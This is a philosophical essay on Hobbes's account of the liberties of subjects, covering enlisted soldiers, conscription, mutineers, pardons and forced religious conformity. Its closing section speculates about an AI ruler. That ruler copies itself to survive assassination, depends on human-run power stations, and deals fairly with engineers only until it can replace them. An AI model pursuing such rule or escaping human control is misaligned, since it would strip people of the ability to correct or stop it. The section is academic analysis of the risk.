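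### The man who has enlisted

Hobbes says that someone who enrols as a soldier, or takes pay in advance, can no longer use a timid nature as an excuse. He must go to the battle and may not run from it without his captain's permission.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thinks this duty is inconsistent with the rest of Hobbes's theory. In a passage that Sreedhar quotes, Walzer says that a soldier can sell his labour but can neither sell nor give away his right of self-defence, which must sometimes include a right to run away. He concludes that for Hobbes "there can be no obligation to die of any sort".

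Baumgold bases the soldier's duty to fight on a separate "soldier contract" and assumes without argument that a soldier who makes it gives up the right of self-defence. Sreedhar borrows the term and argues for the claim. She reasons that giving up the right of self-preservation would defeat the purpose of the social contract, but not a man's purpose in enlisting, since he presumably isn't trying to improve his chances of survival. The sovereign also couldn't maintain an effective army if soldiers kept this right. Sreedhar thinks the soldier may still defend himself against the enemy, but must obey even if obedience will probably kill him, as when a sergeant in Locke's example orders a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects* also bases the duty on a specific contract to take risks, not on the social contract.

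I think Hobbes needs less than this. Risking one's life is different from giving it up, and most soldiers survive most battles. An enlisted soldier gives up one way of staying alive, running away, but he keeps others, including his musket and the help of his comrades. So he can have a duty to stay and fight without giving up the right to resist anyone who tries to kill him. On this reading, Walzer may be right that nobody has a duty to die, but it doesn't follow that an enlisted soldier may run away.

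Locke's example of a soldier ordered to almost certain death is difficult for both readings. The soldier could claim the excuse that Hobbes gives anyone who breaks the law to escape immediate death. Sreedhar has to say that the soldier's contract removes this excuse. On the other reading, the soldier has promised only to take risks, so he may refuse, but this requires an exception to Hobbes's rule that a soldier may not run from battle without his captain's leave. Hobbes doesn't discuss hopeless orders, so the text doesn't settle whether the soldier may refuse.

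In 2004, the US Army charged eighteen reservists in Iraq who had refused to drive a fuel convoy along a dangerous 207-mile route in unarmoured trucks without an armed escort. Sreedhar thinks Hobbes would call their refusal unjust if they had volunteered. He would probably excuse any reservists the army had kept in service after their terms ended, because they would be more like conscripts. The weaker account of the soldier's promise gives the same result, since the journey was risky but not hopeless.

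### When everyone has to serve

Hobbes says that everyone able to bear arms has to fight when defending the state requires all of them at once, because otherwise they would have set up the state in vain. Nobody can send a substitute then, since everyone who could take his place already has to serve. Fear doesn't excuse anyone either, because a state that needs everyone can't make allowances for men who would run away.

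In the Review and Conclusion of *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds a law of nature that requires everyone to protect in war, "as much as in him lieth", the authority that protects him in peace. Taken alone, this law seems to withdraw the liberty to avoid battle. The Josias' *War in the Hobbesian State* describes war as the greatest limit to the sovereign's authority and asks whether subjects have a duty to protect their own protection.

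Hobbes's reason for the law suggests a narrower duty. He argues that a man who claims a natural right to preserve his own body can't also claim a natural right to destroy the person whose strength preserves him. This is a good reason not to join the enemy, but a man who stays at home during a foreign campaign doesn't destroy anyone. The law also concerns wars in which the sovereign's authority needs protection, and a king who invades a weak neighbour may be in no danger. Even when he is in danger, paying for a substitute is one way to protect him. So the law largely repeats the rule about emergencies and leaves the liberty intact in other wars.

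The law also fills a gap in Hobbes's rule that obedience lasts only as long as protection. Subjects who waited to see whether the sovereign would survive an invasion could cause his defeat. The law requires them to help while he is in danger but not yet defeated.

Sreedhar argues that even in an emergency, ordinary subjects have a weaker duty than enlisted soldiers. They must do what they can, but they needn't obey every order regardless of the risk. Her evidence includes the phrase "as much as in him lieth" and the Latin edition, where Hobbes extends the duty to anyone who can "contribute something, however little, to victory". The Latin wording gives her less support than she thinks, because it extends the duty to people who can't fight but doesn't excuse those who can. A healthy man still can't choose kitchen work if the sovereign needs him to fight.

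The phrase from the Review and Conclusion gives her better support, since it probably excuses a man who tries to stand his ground and panics. Hobbes gave the condemned man a very similar excuse in *The Elements of Law*. In an emergency, then, the liberty to avoid battle is reduced to an excuse for people who can't control their fear.

### Whether frightened people will fight

Even if subjects have a duty to fight, they might not fight, because each soldier may be safer if he runs. If his comrades hold the line without him, he is out of danger, and if they don't, he has already begun his escape. Richard Flathman, another critic whom Sreedhar cites, suspects that Hobbes's Leviathan is a "paper tiger".

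In *Hobbes and the Right of Self-Defence*, Geraint Morgan identifies three appeals by which Hobbes tried to persuade people to use the right cautiously, and thinks they all fail:

- **Gallantry:** people don't want others to think them vain or cowardly.
- **Reasonableness:** people should temper logic with prudence and common sense.
- **Theology:** Christ did not defend himself against lawful Roman authority, although he had a natural right to do so.

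Morgan's criticism of gallantry applies well to soldiers. Hobbes calls flight dishonourable, but the dishonour will stop only men who value honour more than their lives, and he thinks such men are rare. Christ's example is even less useful to a general, who wants his men to fight and not to accept death quietly.

But a sovereign has other ways to raise an army. The threat of execution discourages desertion, and pay attracts men who are less afraid than most. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, Hobbes says that soldiers may need fortitude, but it is better for everyone if other private men are less daring. Sreedhar adds that the army gives reckless people something useful to do, when they might otherwise cause trouble at home. So most subjects can be timid as long as the state can hire enough bold soldiers.

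This is less reassuring in an emergency, when the state needs timid people to fight too. Sreedhar admits that people accustomed to peace are unlikely to make good soldiers. She thinks a wise sovereign would teach patriotic or religious duties that go beyond self-interest, and would go to war only in self-defence.

### Peter in a war of conquest and an invasion

If the king calls up Peter and 999 others to conquer a province overseas, Peter's belief that the war is foolish and wrong doesn't entitle him to refuse. The king judges when to make war, and Hobbes holds that states are at liberty to invade one another. Peter may still offer a substitute, and the king's officers will decide whether the man is fit to serve. He may also stay away because he is afraid, and only he can judge how afraid he is, but the king may still hang him for staying away.

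The king might reply that an enemy will attack from the province unless he takes it first, so Peter's refusal puts the whole country at risk. If Peter may reject this argument, he is judging public safety for himself, and Hampton's objection about private judgment applies. But if Peter must accept the king's word, the king can abolish the liberty by calling every war an emergency. Ristroph, who also has a chapter in *Hobbes Today*, thinks that subjects may protect themselves from immediate threats but must leave the strategy for their long-term safety to the sovereign. Under this division, the king decides whether the country needs the province.

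Peter can answer without questioning the king's strategy. An emergency exists only when the country needs everyone who can fight, and by asking for a thousand men, the king has shown that he doesn't need everyone. Hobbes reasons similarly when he lets subjects sue a sovereign who claims money under an existing law.

The king could avoid this answer by calling up every able man for the conquest, but then he would have few people left to bake bread or bring in the harvest. That loss of labour discourages him from inventing emergencies, though the deterrent would disappear if he no longer needed people to fight or work for him. If he called up every able man anyway, Peter would have to go, because the king judges what defence requires. The liberty to avoid battle is therefore less secure than the condemned man's liberty to resist the hangman, which no declaration by the sovereign can remove.

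If a foreign army lands and the king summons everyone who can carry a weapon, Peter must fight as well as he can, though he is as frightened as before. The king judges that the country needs everyone, and Peter judges only whether the king can still protect him. Once the enemy controls Peter's town and offers him his life and freedom in return for obedience, he may accept. If he had enlisted, he would have to hold out as long as the king's army stayed in the field and could supply him.

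## Rebels who already face death

Suppose forty conscripts don't want to sail for the king's war of conquest. Each of them could stay away out of fear without injustice. Instead they lock up their captain, kill a sentry and seize a fort, and the king will hang them all if he catches them. Each may resist the hangman, as any condemned criminal may. If they may also defend the fort together, they are a greater threat to the king.

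Hobbes discusses rebels who already face death in chapter 21, paragraph 17 of *Leviathan*. Gutnick Allen (2016) points out in *Thomas Hobbes's Theory of Crime and Punishment* that Bramhall was responding to this paragraph when he called *Leviathan* a "Rebel's catechism".

### Defending others to save oneself

In the paragraph, Hobbes makes four claims, in this order:

1. Nobody may resist the sovereign's sword to defend another man, guilty or innocent.
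2. But if many men have already resisted the sovereign unjustly, or committed a capital crime, and each of them expects death, they may join together and defend one another.
3. Their first breach of duty was unjust. Taking up arms afterwards to maintain what they have done is "no new unjust act", and it is not unjust at all if they only defend their persons.
4. An offer of pardon ends the plea of self-defence for those who receive it, and they may no longer help the rest.

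The first claim rules out help from people who are not in danger themselves. If Peter's brother rows out to the fort with a musket, he acts unjustly, because he was not already facing hanging.

The second claim seems to contradict the first, since each of the forty men in the fort is defending the other thirty-nine. According to Gutnick Allen, Robert Filmer noticed this and thought the liberty undermined the sovereign's power to punish criminals.

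Hobbes explains that the men "but defend their lives". When Peter guards the north wall, he protects the man on the south wall, but he does it to save himself, because he will die if the fort falls. *Hobbesian Slavery* attributes to Hobbes a general rule that people who may resist separately may also band together to improve their chances. Gutnick Allen adds that the criminals may defend only those who are defending them at the same time, and only while they all face execution. A son may not fight the officers who come for his father, because the son isn't facing death himself.

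On this reading, the liberty doesn't cover everything the mutineers might do for one another. Suppose Peter finds an unguarded path and could escape for good, but goes back for a wounded friend. He is risking his life for someone else, which is forbidden under the first claim. The same is true of a man who stays behind, facing certain death, so that the others can escape. Hobbes doesn't discuss such cases, and during a siege it would often be hard to tell why someone was fighting.

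The third claim also distinguishes two uses of the fort. If the mutineers keep it as a base and charge passing ships a toll, they are maintaining what they have done. They commit no new injustice, but the old one continues, much as a thief who keeps a stolen horse continues the first theft without committing a second. If they shoot only at soldiers who come to seize them, they do nothing unjust.

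### Whether the mutineers are still subjects

Gutnick Allen thinks the paragraph covers both rebels, whom she places outside the state, and criminals, who are still subjects. If rebels are outside the state, nothing they do can be an injustice to the sovereign. This fits Hobbes's remark, which Sreedhar quotes, that rebellion is "but war renewed".

Gutnick Allen's evidence about the criminals is Hobbes's rule that an offer of pardon makes their further resistance unlawful. For Hobbes, obligations come only from covenants, and an offer of pardon isn't a covenant, so the offer can't create a new duty. The men must therefore have had a duty to lay down their arms all along, and only their need to defend themselves excused them from it.

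This is a good argument, but it seems to prove more than she wants. Hobbes applies the rule on pardon to everyone in the paragraph, including those who "have already resisted the Soveraign Power unjustly", so the rebels must still have obligations too. This is plausible, because breaking a contract doesn't usually release a person from it. The king may treat the mutineers as enemies, but they are still bound by what they promised their fellow subjects.

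### Continuing a rebellion and starting one

According to course notes from Pomona College, Hobbes holds that nobody may start a rebellion, but that someone already in one may keep fighting if surrender would mean death. Sreedhar doubts that he can maintain this distinction. Martinich quotes her as saying that if self-preservation justifies people in continuing a rebellion, there is "no reason to think they are not justified in starting one" on the same ground.

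Martinich compares this to the defence of a driver who has run a red light. Once he is in the middle of the junction, he is right to keep going, but it doesn't follow that he was right to enter it. The mutineers need to fight for their lives only because they mutinied. Martinich adds that Hobbes clearly thinks the first act of rebellion is unjust, and that Sreedhar should have said that Hobbes was inconsistent on this point.

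Whether Sreedhar or Martinich is right depends on Sreedhar's premise that people who start a rebellion can have the same reason as those who continue one. Martinich's example assumes that the driver was safe until he ran the light. If a lorry with no brakes had been coming up behind him, he would have had the same reason to enter the junction as to keep going. So Sreedhar's inference works if people can face death from their sovereign before they have wronged him.

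Hobbes's own principles allow innocent people to defend one another when the sovereign tries to kill them. If the forty conscripts had stayed at home out of fear, they would have done nothing unjust, yet the king could still have sent soldiers to hang them. Hobbes says the guilty may defend their lives as well as the innocent, which implies that the innocent may too. It would be odd if these men had to murder a sentry before they could defend one another. The same applies to a town whose inhabitants the king has decided to massacre. In such cases Sreedhar is right, and even firing the first shot is not unjust.

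These cases also cause some trouble for Martinich's own position. He says that a right to resist immediate attacks does not put subjects in a position to organise a rebellion, which seems correct for people who are only discontented. But the men in the fort may organise for weeks before anyone attacks them, since Hobbes requires only that each of them "expecteth death".

Sreedhar argues for a wider right than this. In a passage that Gutnick Allen quotes, she starts from her claim that a subject who judges himself unprotected owes no obedience, and adds that joining others to bring about political change may then be his best chance of survival. She concludes that Hobbes is committed to a right of rebellion. This argument could cover farmers who think the king's taxes will starve some of them in five years, though nobody has threatened to kill them.

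Gutnick Allen makes three objections:

- **Directness:** the liberties allow only a direct and proportionate response to danger. A starving man may take food, but nothing in Hobbes suggests that he may steal money, even if poverty is the reason he is starving. Changing the government is a still more distant remedy.
- **Status:** people whom the state really has stopped protecting are no longer subjects. They may do what they judge best for their safety, but that is the liberty everyone has outside a state and not a special right to rebel.
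- **Punishment:** in chapter 30, Hobbes advises a sovereign who faces a "Commotion" born of great need to punish its leaders and spare the "poore seduced People". He wouldn't recommend punishing the leaders, she thinks, if they had acted within their rights.

The objection about punishment is the weakest, because Hobbes's sovereign may also punish people who have done nothing unjust, such as the frightened conscript who stays at home. The objection about status leaves the king with much the same problem, since the farmers would still be in arms and have decided for themselves that his protection had failed.

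The objection about directness is stronger, and it fits Hobbes's distinction between men who maintain what they have done and men who defend only their persons. But it does not always separate self-defence from rebellion. If the king has sworn to kill everyone in the town, the townspeople may not be safe while he rules, and overthrowing him could be as direct a response as fighting his soldiers. The farmers have no such excuse, and even the townspeople would gain no authority to choose a new ruler for the rest of the country.

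### Harsh sentences and pardons

The paragraph also creates an incentive that a sovereign might not expect, because a threat meant to prevent mutiny can give mutineers a reason to keep fighting together. Suppose the king announces that he will hang all forty mutineers. Anyone who surrenders will die, while anyone who holds out has perhaps a one-in-five chance of escaping by sea. They should therefore all keep fighting, and each man's chances improve if the others stay.

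Hobbes recognised this effect in *Of the Causes of Rebellion*, a chapter of *The Elements of Law*. He says that fear of pain, rather than present pain, disposes people to sedition. His example is a multitude who have taken part in a crime "worthy of death" and then take up arms together because they fear the punishment.

If the king offers a pardon to everyone except the two ringleaders, Peter can save his life by walking out of the gate, so he loses his right to fight along with his main reason for fighting. The ringleaders may still defend themselves, but Peter may not help them.

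Sheridan explains this change by saying that a pardoned man who fights on is making a private judgment about good and evil. But Peter might fight for the ringleaders because they are his friends, even if he agrees that they deserve to hang. A simpler explanation is that he no longer needs their help to save his own life, so Hobbes's ban on defending others applies to him again.

The mutineers can't prevent this by swearing beforehand to refuse separate pardons. In a passage of chapter 18 that Sheridan quotes, Hobbes says subjects may not make a new covenant among themselves to obey someone else without the sovereign's permission. An oath to follow the ringleaders against the king would be such a covenant. The oath probably wouldn't hold for long anyway, since each man joined to save himself. In the Renascence Editions text of chapter 17, Hobbes says that even a great multitude can expect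 no defence if its members follow their own judgments.

Hobbes also says in *Of the Causes of Rebellion* that rebels have no hope of success unless they can communicate, have enough people and weapons, and agree on a leader. The king's pardon would quickly reduce their numbers and make each man wonder who was secretly negotiating.

But in chapter 21 Hobbes is explaining what rebels may justly do, and he doesn't himself recommend pardon as a way to divide them. In chapter 30 he advises sparing the followers, which would have a similar result, but Gutnick Allen's explanation for this advice is that the sovereign failed to teach them their duty.

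Gutnick Allen reports that Clarendon thought Hobbes gave the sovereign only "very childish security" against this sort of rebellion. The power to pardon is better security than Clarendon allows, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the rebels have to believe the offer. Hobbes requires an "assurance" of pardon when he discusses confession, but mentions only an "offer" when he discusses rebels. If the king pardoned the last garrison that mutinied and then hanged the men anyway, Peter still has good reason to expect death, and Hobbes's reason for letting him fight still applies.

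The other weakness is that frequent pardons encourage the next mutiny. Hobbes says it would be madness to rebel without hope of success "when to fail is to die the death of a traitor". Conscripts who expect a pardon have much less to fear from failure. So before a mutiny the king wants everyone to believe he will hang mutineers, but once it has begun he does better to spare most of them.

### A crowd and a people

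Most other sixteenth- and seventeenth-century writers who defended resistance gave the right to a people as a whole. Gutnick Allen describes one example, the *Vindiciae, Contra Tyrannos* (1579), a French Protestant treatise in which the people are a corporation that owns the kingdom. The king is greater than any individual but less than the people as a whole. The people can act against him only through their magistrates, as a child acts through a guardian. Private individuals may resist a usurper, but not a lawful king who has become a tyrant. In 1642 Henry Parker used similar arguments to defend the English Parliament against Charles I.

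The Spanish theologian Francisco Suárez also held that the state as a whole could depose a tyrant after public deliberation. The Scottish writer George Buchanan went further and argued that individuals could kill one.

Hobbes answers that without their sovereign the people are only a crowd, so no magistrates could speak for them against the king. He also rejects Suárez's idea that deposing a tyrant punishes him. He argues in *Of the Causes of Rebellion* that punishment is unjust unless a judgment comes first, and that subjects have no power to judge their sovereign.

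The forty men in the fort are therefore a crowd and not a people, though they fight side by side. Each has his own right to resist, which the king can end by pardoning him. The right Parker claimed belonged to Parliament as a whole, so pardoning a few members would not have affected it. In the *Vindiciae*, magistrates may remove a king only if there is a serious public grievance, such as his overturning the law or the church of God. Peter needs no grievance and may fight even if he was entirely in the wrong, but only to save his own life.

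## Inward faith, outward conformity and commands against salvation

The mutineers in the fort fight because they fear death. A believer may fear hell more, and then the threat of execution is much less effective. Suppose a weaver named Joan thinks that God will damn her if she kneels before an image in the king's church. The king can hang her for refusing, but she thinks the punishment for obeying would be far worse.

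Hobbes considered this fear a danger to every Christian state. In chapter 38 of *Leviathan*, he says that no state can stand if anyone except the sovereign can give greater rewards than life or inflict greater punishments than death. Heaven and hell are greater, so if Joan believes a preacher who threatens her with hell, he has more power over her than the king does.

### When obedience would be madness

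Chapter 43 of *Of a Christian Common-Wealth* begins with the conflict between obeying God and obeying man, which Hobbes calls the most frequent pretext for civil war in Christian countries. He concedes that someone who receives two contrary commands and knows that one is God's ought to obey God, even against his lawful sovereign. Refusing the sovereign's command is unjust if the subject can obey it without losing eternal life, but if obeying would mean eternal death, "it were madnesse to obey it".

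People rarely know which commands are God's. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that God now speaks only through the scriptures, which people understand differently. Subjects know what their prince commands, but not whether it contradicts the word of God. In *Leviathan*, he adds that false teachers have always used God's name to gain power.

Hobbes therefore wants Joan to learn what salvation requires, rather than compare each of the king's orders with the Bible. He tries to show that salvation requires very little.

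### Faith and obedience

For Hobbes, salvation requires only faith in Christ and obedience to God's laws. Nobody obeys perfectly, so God accepts a serious effort to obey. His laws are the laws of nature, and the chief of them is to keep covenants, which requires subjects to obey the sovereign they have set up. The Bible's other precepts are only advice unless the sovereign has made them law. A subject who obeys the sovereign is therefore already doing much of what God asks.

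The faith required for salvation is the single belief that Jesus is the Christ, the king whom God had promised through the prophets. Hobbes argues that the gospels were written to establish this belief and that the apostles preached it. He also argues that faith has to be easy. The thief who died on the cross beside Jesus was saved, though he showed no belief except that Jesus was a king. If salvation required people to accept every disputed doctrine, nothing would be as hard as being a Christian. Other beliefs, such as the resurrection, follow from the belief that Jesus is the Christ, so a person who holds it holds them implicitly, even if she can't work out the connection.

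A Christian king allows belief in this article, so Hobbes thinks the king's subjects can always obey him without risking their salvation, even if he draws false conclusions from it and orders people to teach them. St Paul says that a man who builds with hay and stubble on the true foundation will lose his work but still reach heaven. Hobbes infers that a subject who only believes what her lawful teacher tells her is safer still. If a subject objects that the king is wrong about images, Hobbes replies that she can't be the judge, because the question is whether she has to obey.

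A king who isn't a Christian might forbid belief in the article itself. Hobbes answers that such an order has no effect because, as he argues in chapter 32, we can't change our opinions at will. A king can order people standing in bright sunshine to say that it is raining, but he can't make them believe it. Faith is also "internall, and invisible", so the king can't tell whether his order has worked.

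The sovereign can, however, command speech and gesture. *Thomas Hobbes and the Problem of Self-Censorship* quotes Hobbes on a Christian whose ruler orders him to deny Christ aloud: "Profession with the tongue is but an externall thing". The spoken denial, like a bow, shows only that the Christian obeys his ruler.

### Naaman in the temple of Rimmon

Hobbes's biblical authority for this is the story of Naaman, a Syrian commander who converted to the God of Israel. Naaman promised to sacrifice to no other god, but he asked the prophet Elisha for pardon for bowing to the idol Rimmon, which he had to do when the king of Syria leaned on his arm to worship. Elisha told him to go in peace. In chapter 42 Hobbes concludes that any Christian may do the same if he keeps his faith in his heart.

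An obvious objection is that Christ said he would deny anyone who denied him before men. Hobbes replies, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that when a sovereign compels an act, and the subject performs it only because the law requires it, "that action is not his, but his sovereign's". Naaman's worship of Rimmon was therefore the king of Syria's act.

Hobbes expected Christian readers to find such outward conformity disgraceful, so he asks them to imagine a man in a Christian country who is secretly a Muslim. His sovereign orders him to attend church on pain of death. If they say that he should die rather than go, they allow everyone to disobey for the sake of religion, true or false. If they say that he should go, a Christian who refuses a similar order in a Muslim country "alloweth to himself that which he denieth to another" (Renascence Editions text).

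This argument works well against people who want an exemption only for their own religion, but less well against someone who would let both men stay at home. Hobbes thinks exempting both would ruin the state, yet he already allows a frightened conscript to stay at home and allows the sovereign to hang him for it. He needs a reason to think religious refusals are more dangerous.

### Who is responsible for an obedient act

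The rule about obedient acts seems to contradict authorisation. If Naaman owns everything his king does, he also owns the order to bow, and so is responsible for the bow after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this problem is new in *Leviathan*, since in the earlier books the sovereign alone answers for what he does. One solution it reports is that, for Hobbes, authorising an act doesn't make a person morally responsible for it, though we usually think it does.

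The case of Uriah supports this solution. David did him no injustice but still sinned against God, and Hobbes doesn't suggest that Uriah shared the sin. Authorisation limits what a subject can complain of, but it leaves the guilt before God with the ruler. Likewise, Naaman can't accuse his king of injustice for making him bow, and God won't hold him guilty of idolatry.

Hobbes says that a man who gets someone else to break the law for him shares the guilt. But that man chose the particular crime, whereas subjects who authorise a sovereign choose peace and have no particular order in mind. Hobbes also limits his rule to acts done "without the inward approbation" of the subject, so an officer who enjoys burning heretics can't put all the blame on the king.

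The rule applies to much more than bowing, however. A jailer who drowns prisoners on orders he hates would also be a mere instrument. The encyclopedia suggests that Hobbes wanted to reassure Christians that God would not punish them for wrongs their sovereign ordered, since otherwise nobody could reasonably expect them to obey. Oddly, this reassurance takes away the best religious reason for refusing from a jailer who thinks the drownings are sinful, while a son may refuse to execute his father because he couldn't bear the disgrace.

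### Who counts as a martyr

If every Christian may behave like Naaman, the early Christians who were killed for refusing to honour Roman gods seem to have died needlessly. Hobbes raises this objection in chapter 42 and answers it by narrowing the meaning of "martyr". The word means a witness, and a witness must have seen what he testifies to. Strictly, then, the only martyrs of Christ were disciples who had known him and saw him after the resurrection. Later preachers could only repeat what those disciples had said, so Hobbes calls them "second martyrs".

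For Hobbes, even a second martyr must testify that Jesus is the Christ, since no other doctrine is worth dying for. He must also have a calling to preach, and he must preach to unbelievers, because believers don't need a witness. Christ sent his disciples out as sheep among wolves, Hobbes says, "not as sheep to other sheep". Someone who starts preaching on his own authority has no obligation to die for it, and he shouldn't complain if he gets no reward from those who never employed him.

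By this definition, nobody can be a martyr by dissenting from the church in a Christian country. John Lilburne, whom the Star Chamber had whipped over a book against the bishops, was suffering for an opinion about church government, and Joan would be dying for one about images. Hobbes says that people who oppose the state for such doctrines are "very far" from being martyrs.

Hobbes had been harsher in *De Cive* (1642). Near the end of that book, he says that Christians under a non-Christian ruler should obey him in worldly matters but follow a Christian church in worship. If the ruler forbids this, they may not resist, because they have covenanted not to, so they must go to Christ through martyrdom. In *Leviathan* (1651), they have "the licence that Naaman had" to bow, and needn't put themselves in danger.

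The change leaves it unclear whether people who don't use the permission act unjustly. Hobbes says that refusal is unjust whenever a person could obey without losing her salvation. If no one loses her salvation by bowing, a Christian who dies for refusing to bow would seem to have acted unjustly. Yet Hobbes says that believers who put themselves in danger should expect their reward in heaven. He may be thinking only of those with a calling to preach. The liberty to refuse a dishonourable task would also let an ordinary believer refuse, as long as the state could manage without her bow, but Hobbes doesn't apply it here.

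Both books forbid believers to fight for their religion. In *Leviathan* Hobbes argues that anyone who isn't glad of a just occasion for martyrdom lacks the faith he professes and is using it as a cover for disobedience. This is unfair to many believers, since a man can be sure of heaven and still want to stay with his children. Hobbes's own principles also allow members of a congregation, whatever they believe, to defend one another on the same terms as the mutineers if soldiers come to kill them all.

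### Inner freedom, or only silence

In *Hobbes and Religious Freedom* (2022), Nicholas Jolley rejects the common opinion that Hobbes cared little about religious freedom. He points out that Hobbes tries to answer the charge that an absolute state leaves no room for freedom of conscience and worship. In chapter 47 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes also praises independent congregations, which run their own affairs without bishops or a national church. Chapter 46 further supports Jolley's view, since Hobbes there condemns officials who investigate the opinions of people who already conform in speech and action. He says it is against the law of nature to force a man to accuse himself of his opinions when his actions are lawful.

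These passages suggest that Hobbes wanted sovereigns to leave people's beliefs alone, and perhaps much of their worship too, but they don't give Joan a right to worship as she likes. If the king permits independent congregations, her freedom to join one is an everyday liberty, which he can withdraw. A king who sends inquisitors ignores the law of nature, but he answers for that only to God.

Patterson-Tutschka (2015), in *A mark of the beast*, takes the opposite view. She reads Hobbes alongside seventeenth-century disputes about implicit faith, which means accepting what an authority teaches without knowing all of it. She argues that subjects profess implicit faith when they authorise the sovereign, and that Hobbes vigorously rejects liberty of conscience as Protestants of his time understood it. In *Keeping the Commonwealth Safe* (2016), she adds that the search for salvation in *Leviathan*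 begins as a private relationship with God but comes to need the sovereign, who directs it as head of the church.

Chapter 43 strongly supports this. Hobbes thinks God gives people faith through teachers, which is why nearly everyone in Christian countries accepts the Bible and hardly anyone elsewhere does. The sovereign decides who may teach. He can't order Joan to think that kneeling is harmless, but he can choose the pastor who teaches her children, and her grandchildren will probably kneel without hesitation.

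Hobbes does not guarantee subjects even the right to stay silent. Naaman had to bow, and a Christian may have to say aloud that he doesn't believe in Christ. Subjects keep the freedom to disagree inwardly with what they say. This immunity is real, because no law can oblige anyone to believe. But it depends largely on rulers' inability to see or alter people's beliefs, and the argument of chapter 43 offers little to restrain a ruler who could.

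Forced conformity also harms the ruler. Hoye (2024), in *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, argues that Hobbes cared a great deal about the ruler's character, and that flagrant vice can corrode a state even in quiet times. A king who makes thousands of people bow to an idol they despise gets their obedience without their inner consent, and he won't know how many of them would fight for him if an enemy invaded. Their inner resistance breaks no covenant, and it may stay harmless for years, until they discover how many of their neighbours share it. Hobbes doubts that any infidel king would be so unreasonable as to persecute a subject who intends to obey him until Christ returns.

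### Whether fear of hell creates a liberty

Hobbes's remark about madness shows that he didn't think staying alive must always come first. Joan chooses the lesser evil, just as a man does when he fights his executioner, but for her the lesser evil is death. One could describe her as preserving herself for eternity, since Hobbes measures eternal life and present life on the same scale. But a right of self-preservation that broad would excuse anyone who thought an order would damn him.

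Hobbes avoids this by arguing that the conflict hardly ever arises. His list of true liberties in chapter 21 doesn't include disobeying to save one's soul. Joan's fear is more dangerous to the sovereign than a condemned man's struggle because a whole congregation can share it, a preacher can direct it, and the threat of execution can't outweigh it. If everyone could disobey on this ground, the preacher would soon be the real ruler. On Sreedhar's principle of necessity, then, subjects have to give up their own judgment of what religion requires them to do in public, but they needn't give up the right to resist execution.

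This suits the narrow view of the liberties, because the sovereign gives up only control over belief, which he never had. It gives the broad view little support, since worship isn't on Hobbes's list of what people need to live well. Hampton's objection is harder to answer here than in the other cases. Hobbes can tell Joan that she is wrong about images, but he has already admitted that a person who faces damnation would be mad to obey, so if she isn't persuaded, he has to rely on the king's pastors to change her mind.

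The true liberties of subjects are more likely to rest ultimately on the purpose of the covenant, which is peace and security in this life, than on whatever people fear most. If they rested on the greatest fear, the fear of hell would create the strongest liberty, but Hobbes grants almost no liberty on that basis. Self-preservation matters so much because it is the main part of the covenant's purpose.

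## Whether the right to resist matters against an overwhelmingly powerful AI ruler

Hobbes's sovereign needs other people to carry out his orders. To hang a mutineer, he needs soldiers to make the arrest, a jailer and a hangman, any of whom might refuse. Machines could one day do all these jobs, and some writers think artificial intelligence (AI) may itself become the ruler. Hobbes's reasons for letting a man resist his executioner don't depend on how strong the executioner is, so the man would presumably keep this right against a machine. But he might have no chance of escaping, and it isn't obvious how much the right would then matter.

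### Two meanings of "AI Leviathan"

Some writers who warn of an AI Leviathan mean a human government that uses AI to watch and control people. This is mostly what Samuel Hammond means in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). He imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could respond by getting used to being visible, lining their houses with lead, or setting up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is a technology of this kind, and that fear of its misuse could lead to a single world power that keeps order by mass surveillance.

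Hammond worries as much about governments becoming too weak. His second essay places liberal democracy in a "narrow corridor" between despotism and anarchy, a phrase he takes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In his third essay, the American government adapts too slowly, and private companies and gated towns take over most of its work. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) similarly considers how advanced AI could leave a society with a despotic Leviathan or an absent one.

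Other writers use "Leviathan" to mean an AI ruler, a system that itself holds final governing authority. A newsletter essay, *The ASI Leviathan*, argues that a superintelligence "must rule to shepherd human flourishing". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) warns that people may accept such a ruler without compulsion, because they want the knowledge it promises. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the name for a group of AI agents that pool their power to stop other AIs from exploiting them, and lists concentration of power and collusion among the risks. Humans aren't parties to the AIs' agreement, so on Hobbes's principles it would give the group no authority over them.

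The political theorist David Runciman compares the state itself to an artificial agent in his talk *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) and his book *The Handover*. According to Engelsberg Ideas' review of the book, *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), Runciman thinks that people surrendered much of their freedom to states and corporations long ago, and that both are in effect robots, built to be more predictable than the people inside them. Another reviewer, Blake Smith, reports that Runciman also thinks states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI.

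Hobbes gives Runciman good support in the introduction to *Leviathan*, where he calls the state an "artificial man". But he also calls the state's magistrates and officers its joints, and these are people, so the state can stop functioning if enough of them refuse to act. Kirkus Reviews' *The Handover* quotes Runciman as saying that states and corporations are "both like and unlike AIs", and this dependence on people seems to me the most important difference.

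### Whether the weakest could still kill the strongest

Below, I apply Hobbes's premises about equality and irresistible power to an AI ruler, which neither Hobbes nor these writers do.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that people need a covenant because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that this rough equality of power depends on human bodies being vulnerable, mortal and unable to be in two places at once. None of this applies straightforwardly to an AI system, which may be able to copy itself. An assassin who destroyed one copy of an AI ruler might leave other copies in power.

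People acting together might do better, because an AI ruler needs electricity and computers, and a large enough group could perhaps cut off the power. So of the two ways Hobbes says the weakest can kill the strongest, secret plotting would probably fail, but joining with others might work for as long as people ran the power stations. If machines ran and guarded the stations, even a large group would have little hope.

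Hobbes partly foresaw the objection that people might not be equal. In chapter 15 he says that even if nature has made them unequal, they must treat one another as equals, because those who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms. This is a good argument for a ruler who needs its subjects' agreement. An AI ruler that can't run its power stations without engineers has a reason to offer them decent terms, but only until it can replace them.

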